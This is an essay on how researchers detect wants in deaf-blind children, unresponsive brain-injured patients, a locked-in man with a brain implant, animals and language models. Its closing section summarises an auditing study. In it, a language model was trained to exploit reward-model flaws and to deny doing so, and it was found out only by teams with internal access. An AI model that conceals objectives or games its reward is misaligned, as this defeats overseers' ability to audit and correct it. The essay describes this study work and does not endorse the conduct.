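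The researchers analysed an hour of film of each child, in which Nuccio tapped Ana 299 times and Jad 274 times. About two-thirds of the taps to Ana and four-fifths of those to Jad drew attention to a part of the child's body and how to use it for contact. Most of the others drew attention to something nearby. Both children responded as Nuccio expected more often to the taps about their bodies, and these responses generally increased over time. Lu and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the children understood the taps. The study is therefore better evidence of how an adult can prepare children to make demands than of children making them.

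Lu and colleagues also object to how narrowly others have taught deaf-blind children to communicate. They cite a review of seventeen reports, nearly all of which concerned switches, electronic devices, symbolic objects or communication boards. Adults typically use these to find out whether a child wants food, play or the toilet. But such tools can also hide wants, since a boy who can choose only between a spoon and a ball has no way to ask to go home. Requests for objects are still much easier to check than most other messages, because someone who hands the boy the ball can see whether he throws the spoon away.

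DeafBlind adults still influence the children they teach. Nuccio was trying to learn what Ana and Jad had to express, but she also shaped how they expressed it. She discouraged Ana from exploring things with her mouth, because another person cannot follow a mouth by touch as easily as a hand, and she stroked Jad's curled fingers open.

### Whose want a guided hand expresses

Many teachers put their hands over a child's and guide them through an action until the child begins to take part. This can show a deaf-blind child how to make a sign she cannot see. But if a teacher shapes a girl's hand into the sign for "biscuit" and then gives her one, he has made the request himself. He may believe he has stopped guiding her long before he has, because very slight pressure can guide her without either of them noticing.

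Facilitated communication, which spread through American schools and institutions in the early 1990s, showed how badly this can go wrong. A helper supported the hand or arm of someone with autism or another disability while that person typed. People who had hardly spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences, and many families were overjoyed. The helpers generally believed they were only steadying the hand.

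Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested the method in 1993 with twelve people with autism and nine helpers. They showed pictures to each pair so that neither member could see what the other saw. Sometimes both saw the same picture, sometimes they saw different ones, and sometimes only the person with autism saw one. The pairs typed correct names only when the helper had seen the same picture. When the pictures differed, some typed answers named the helper's picture. Other blinded tests gave similar results.

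Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, had helped a teenage girl to type accusations that her family had abused her. In a test, the girl saw a key while Boynton saw a cup, and they typed "cup". Boynton had sincerely believed that the words were the girl's. She gave up the method and later campaigned against it. In 2003, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues showed that ordinary volunteers make the same mistake. They asked volunteers to answer simple questions by sensing another person's tiny finger movements. The volunteers often answered correctly and credited the answers to the other person, who had not heard the questions.

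Most people in the tests of facilitated communication could see and hear, and the messages were far more elaborate than a child's push to ask for more rocking. But the danger that a partner influences the message may be greater with a deaf-blind child, because the partner can hardly communicate with her without touching her.

Guiding the child's hands from underneath is one improvement. Advice on the Communication Matrix website points out that an adult who grips a child's hands can't tell how much attention she is paying. If her hands rest on the adult's and are free to leave, the adult can tell that she is following for as long as they stay. This shows that she is attending, but the adult may still be choosing where their hands go.

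Giving the child the wrong thing is a good check on a signal she makes unaided, but it is not much use when an adult is holding her hand, because a helper who knows she has the wrong toy may push it away himself. It is better to keep the helper from knowing the right answer, as Wheeler did. One teacher could let a girl choose between a drum and a bell, play with her choice for a while, and put both toys away. A second teacher, who does not know which she chose, would then offer her a still hand. If she made the right sign over many trials, having chosen the drum on some and the bell on others, he could not have supplied it. Someone who knew neither her choice nor the second teacher's guess should judge the sign from film, because people can read too much into even unguided movements.

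By this standard, the first cutting movement in the story of Marie Heurtin's pocket knife counts as the nun's, since she laid one of the girl's hands across the other. The second counts as Heurtin's own, if Arnould is right that the girl made it without help.

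## Finding wants that observers had missed, 2006 to 2026

A teacher can check whether a deaf-blind girl is asking for a particular toy by handing her a different one, but only if she can push it away. This kind of test can't be used with patients in what doctors call a vegetative state. After a severe brain injury, these patients open their eyes, sleep and wake, but do nothing that looks deliberate. Since 2006, researchers have found brain activity in some of them that is very hard to reconcile with doctors' general assumption that they were aware of nothing.

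### Imagining tennis

In 2006, the British neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. They put her in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then relax. At other times they asked her to imagine walking through her house. Imagining tennis produced activity in an area that helps to plan movements, and imagining the walk produced activity in areas used for navigation. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* (Graham, 2021) reports that her brain activity looked just like that of healthy volunteers and stopped when the researchers told her to relax.

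Owen and his colleagues concluded that she understood the instructions and was carrying them out. A change in brain activity on request, in a patient who shows no response at the bedside, is called covert command-following. Critics objected that the word "tennis" might have caused the activity automatically, much as hearing one's own name attracts attention. But an automatic response would probably fade within a few seconds, and hers lasted for the whole half-minute.

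In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others tried the same tasks with 54 patients. Five produced the right brain activity on request, including four of the 23 diagnosed as vegetative. The researchers examined the five again at the bedside and found some sign of awareness in three. If those three wanted anything, a more careful observer might have noticed it. The other two had no visible way of expressing a want.

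The researchers also used the tasks as a code for answering questions. They asked one man, for example, whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and his house for the other. He answered five of six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right only about 3% of the time. His doctors had found no way to communicate with him at the bedside.

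### What a negative result is worth

In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) combined results from 353 adult patients at six centres. Each had tried to follow commands such as "imagine playing tennis" during fMRI, EEG (scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity) or both.

A standard bedside examination had found no response to commands in 241 of these patients. It classed 140 of them as comatose or vegetative, while the other 101 showed some sign of awareness, such as following things with their eyes. The tests detected covert command-following in 60 of the 241 (25%), including 28 of the 140 classed as comatose or vegetative (20%).

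The other 112 patients had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside, so they provide a check on the tests. The tests detected command-following in only 43 of them and missed the other 69 (62%).

| Tests the patient had | Detected among patients with no response at the bedside | Detected among patients who responded at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
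| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

Taking both tests gave patients a second chance to respond, but it also raised the chance of a false positive. Even with both tests, the researchers detected no response in 18 of the 43 patients who had responded at the bedside.

There are several likely reasons for this. Imagining tennis over and over for minutes takes more attention and memory than squeezing a doctor's hand once. Brain-injured patients are also more alert at some times than at others. The researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives, which makes real responses easier to miss. Some tests even missed healthy people: when the centres tried their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, between 70% and 100% of the volunteers showed a response.

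A negative result is therefore very weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. Suppose the tests detect 38% of patients who can follow commands, whether or not they respond at the bedside, and never give a false positive. The 60 positive results would then mean that about 156 of the 241 unresponsive patients could follow commands. The tests would have missed about 96 of them, slightly more than half of the 181 who tested negative. This calculation is only illustrative, because responsive and unresponsive patients may differ in many ways and some of the positives may be false.

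Positive results are more trustworthy than negative ones, but in patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that the two methods measure somewhat different things. Some of the positives could also be mistakes. The proportion of patients with covert command-following ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, probably because the patients differed as well as the methods. A man answering five questions correctly is much stronger evidence than a patient responding to a single command on a single day.

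A portable method that measures blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light into the head has produced a result in the same range. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* reports brain activity on command in 8 of 23 unresponsive patients.

### From following a command to having a want

A woman who imagines tennis because a doctor asks her to has not told him what she wants. If she does it deliberately, she presumably wants something, but it might be to cooperate, to show that she is conscious, or just to have something to do, and the scan looks the same in each case. A patient who can't follow the command and one who could but would rather be left alone also produce the same negative result, so some negative results might be due to a want.

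Answering a question takes more than following a command, because the patient must also work out the answer and remember which task stands for it. *The dissociation between command following and communication in disorders of consciousness* treats the two as separate abilities. Graham describes a man whose doctors had thought him vegetative for 12 years, but who answered 12 questions correctly over several scans. He knew his name, where he was, and the name of a carer he had met only after his injury. He also answered that he enjoyed watching hockey on television and was not in pain.

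Nobody could check his answer about hockey as they could check his name, but his accuracy on the other questions is a good reason to believe it. Graham takes it as evidence that the man had preferences. Enjoying hockey doesn't quite mean wanting to watch it tonight, but a carer who knew he enjoyed it would have a good reason to turn the television on and ask again. The greater limitation is that he could only answer questions somebody thought to ask, so he had no way to bring up a want of his own, such as having his bed moved nearer the window.

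Outsiders are not very good at guessing what to ask. Graham cites a survey in which 82% of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a vegetative state. But he also reviews evidence that healthy people underestimate how highly people with severe disabilities rate their own lives, partly because they underestimate how far people adapt. What a doctor imagines wanting in a patient's place is therefore poor evidence of what the patient wants. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that scans could in principle show whether a patient is capable of making medical decisions, and that the standard of proof should depend on the stakes. This is sensible, since a mistaken "yes" about ending treatment would lead to the patient's death, while one about hockey would only bore them for an hour.

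Another experiment that Graham describes required no instructions. Researchers showed a short film to a man who had been unresponsive for 16 years, and his brain activity rose and fell much as it did in healthy viewers. Graham thinks the man probably felt similar suspense. If so, he may well have wanted the story to turn out a certain way, since people don't normally feel suspense unless they care what happens. But he may just have been following the plot, and even that would have depended on years of understanding speech and watching films.

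### Requests at a letter a minute

In 2019 a German man in his thirties began to make requests through an implant in his brain. He had ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and had lost his speech in 2015. He then communicated through a device that tracked his gaze, and later his family went through letters on paper and watched his eyes. When this became difficult, he asked for another way to communicate. He consented to the operation by moving his eyes while he still could, and a family judge approved it after visiting him. By the time of the operation, nobody could communicate with him reliably.

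Surgeons implanted two 64-electrode arrays in areas of a completely locked-in man's brain that control and plan movement. Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, report that for nearly three months they asked him to attempt or imagine movements and found no consistent response. They then linked the activity of a few brain cells to a tone, which rose in pitch when the cells fired faster. He had to work out for himself how to change the tone, which he could do on the first day. Twelve days later, he matched a target pitch.

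To spell, he listened to a computer voice offering groups of letters. Holding the tone high for about half a second meant yes, and holding it low meant no. He then chose a letter from the group in the same way. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* explains that he had to confirm each selection by repeating it. He produced little more than one character a minute. He tried to spell on 107 days and produced something intelligible on 44 of them.

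On his second day of free spelling he thanked the team. Many later messages were about his care. He wanted socks but no shirt, more frequent gel for his eyes, and a head massage from his mother. He also asked for a beer and goulash soup, which would have had to go through his feeding tube. He invited his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. On the last day that the study covers, he spelled that his greatest wish was to get a new bed and come to a barbecue the next day.

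Most of these messages are demands, and few carers would have thought to ask him whether he wanted goulash soup. Any wants like these went unexpressed before the implant worked, but they were detectable in principle.

Earlier attempts to communicate with completely paralysed people had failed so often that some researchers suspected such people stop having intentions, perhaps because wanting things never leads to anything. This man's requests are evidence against that as a general rule. But he had been without reliable communication for only a few months when he began to spell, so we can infer little from his case about someone who has been cut off for ten years.

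As with facilitated communication, we should ask whose messages these were. Nobody was guiding the man's hand, but the researchers chose which brain cells to use and recalibrated the system during the day. Three of them also judged whether his messages were intelligible, and the family or an experimenter had to agree on what misspelled words meant. One message read "wili ch tool balbum mal laut hoerenzn". A German speaker can recognise this as a request to hear an album by the band Tool played loud, and choosing letters at random would not produce anything so close to a sentence. Before he spelled freely, he had also correctly copied his own name and those of his wife and son.

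A more serious reason for caution is the record of two of the authors, Niels Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary. In 2017 they and others claimed to have obtained yes-or-no answers from completely paralysed patients using near-infrared light. Spüler (2019) disputed this claim in *Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state*. He had also reported his concerns about the researchers' conduct. In *Scientific Misconduct*, a 2019 statement, the DFG, Germany's main research funder, announced that an inquiry had found misrepresentation in the 2017 paper and in a related one from 2019. The researchers had not filmed every session, though they claimed to have done so, and had left out data without saying so. The DFG barred Birbaumer from applying for its funding for five years and Chaudhary for three.

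*PLOS Biology* retracted the 2017 paper that December, and its notice, *Retraction* (2019), records that the authors stood by their data and conclusions. Birbaumer sued the DFG, which announced a settlement in 2022 that would end the sanctions early, in January 2023. He accepted that the DFG had followed its procedures properly, but the court never ruled on whether misconduct had occurred. The DFG took no position on whether the patients had communicated.

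Outside researchers disagreed about how far this should count against the implant study. In Jordan News' *Brain implant allows fully paralyzed patient to communicate*, Natalie Mrachacz-Kersting calls the study solid, while Brendan Allison would take it with "a massive mountain of salt". The study reports the 63 days on which spelling failed and supplies data for others to examine. That answers part of the earlier complaint, but the study would be much more convincing if an independent team got similar results with another patient.

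### Wants in beings that never had a language

All these methods depended on language, because the patients had to understand an instruction or a question. The man with the implant could draw on some thirty years of speaking German. If the reports are right, wants can survive when a person can no longer show them, but these people had acquired language long before. Neither an animal nor a deaf-blind child who has never had a language can follow an instruction to imagine tennis.

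The simplest alternative is to offer a choice between two objects, such as a drum and a bell. If a child takes the drum more often, she may want the drum. But she may instead prefer whatever is on her left, or be drawn to the larger or newer object. Swapping the positions and letting her get used to both objects controls for most of these effects. It is harder to tell whether she wants the drum or merely dislikes the bell, so she also needs the option of taking neither.

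Researchers can also make an animal work for what it chooses. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough reported in 2001 that mink from fur farms would push heavily weighted doors to reach various things, and valued a pool of water most. Shutting the mink out of the pool raised their levels of a stress hormone about as much as shutting them out from their food. Farm cages had no pools, so farmers would have seen no sign that the animals wanted to swim. But the mink in the experiment had already had access to a pool, so the results do not show that mink miss a pool if they have never had one.

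The effort an animal makes can also be a misleading measure of what it wants. Many animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available beside them, so they may like the activity or be exploring. An animal may also push a door just to leave the place it is in, and a strong animal may push harder without having a stronger want. A good comparison is an equally heavy door with nothing behind it. Refusing to push is poor evidence that an animal wants nothing, because it may be tired or frightened, or may not know what is behind the door.

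Learning from reward seems closer to wanting, because the outcome changes what the being does next, but very simple systems can also learn from outcomes. In 1962 the zoologist Adrian Horridge gave headless cockroaches an electric shock whenever one of their legs dropped below a certain level. Each had a headless partner that got the same shocks, whatever the position of its own leg. When Horridge later tested both groups, the first cockroaches kept their legs up better than their partners did, but few people would conclude that a headless cockroach wants to avoid shocks.

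A better test is to change the value of the outcome after the animal has finished learning. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, then made some of them ill after they ate that food away from the lever. When the lever was available again, those rats pressed it less than the others. Pressing now delivered no food, so it could not have taught them that the food had lost its value. They seem to have remembered which food the lever produced and no longer wanted it. Rats with much longer training tend to keep pressing, which suggests that their pressing has become a habit.

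A similar experiment might reveal a want in a child who had never had a language and could not move. An experimenter could have a machine rock her whenever a certain kind of brain activity increased, without telling her anything. If the activity rose more than when the machine rocked her at random, she would have learned from the rocking. The cockroach also learned from its shocks, so it would be better evidence of a want if she produced less of the activity on days when she had just had plenty of rocking, and did so before the machine gave her any more. She might be sleepy on those days, so the experimenter should also check that she would still work for something else, such as having her arm stroked.

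### Language models that write "I want"

Language models learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, in which "I want" is common, so they can write it whether or not they want anything. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung therefore compared what several Claude models said they preferred with what the models did. The models moved around a virtual environment and chose topics of conversation, with rewards and penalties attached to some of the options. Their choices often matched their stated preferences, though more closely in some models and conditions than in others. However, their answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that should have made no difference.

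A match between a child's words and choices would be good evidence of a want. It is weaker evidence in a language model, because the model has learned from text in which people who say they love philosophy also tend to choose it. A model that was only imitating a consistent character would show the same match.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue an objective they had chosen, so they knew what there was to find. The objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents claiming, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. It also exploited some flaws that the documents described but that the researchers had not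 trained it to exploit. They then trained it not to admit any of this.

Four teams tried to discover the model's objective. The three that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. *AuditBench* (2026) extends this approach by comparing auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

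A trained objective is not necessarily a want. A model might add chocolate out of something like habit, with no outcome that would satisfy it. Its use of flaws it had not practised is some evidence against this, because it looks like finding new ways to reach the same goal. But the model had also read many descriptions of systems that behave like this, and may have been acting them out. To help separate habit from pursuit of a high score, the researchers could adapt the rat experiment by convincing the model, without further training, that chocolate now lowers the score. If it kept adding chocolate, that would look like habit, but if it tried something else instead, it would seem to be pursuing the score. That might count as wanting on a dispositional theory of desire, but would leave the question open on a theory that requires pleasure.
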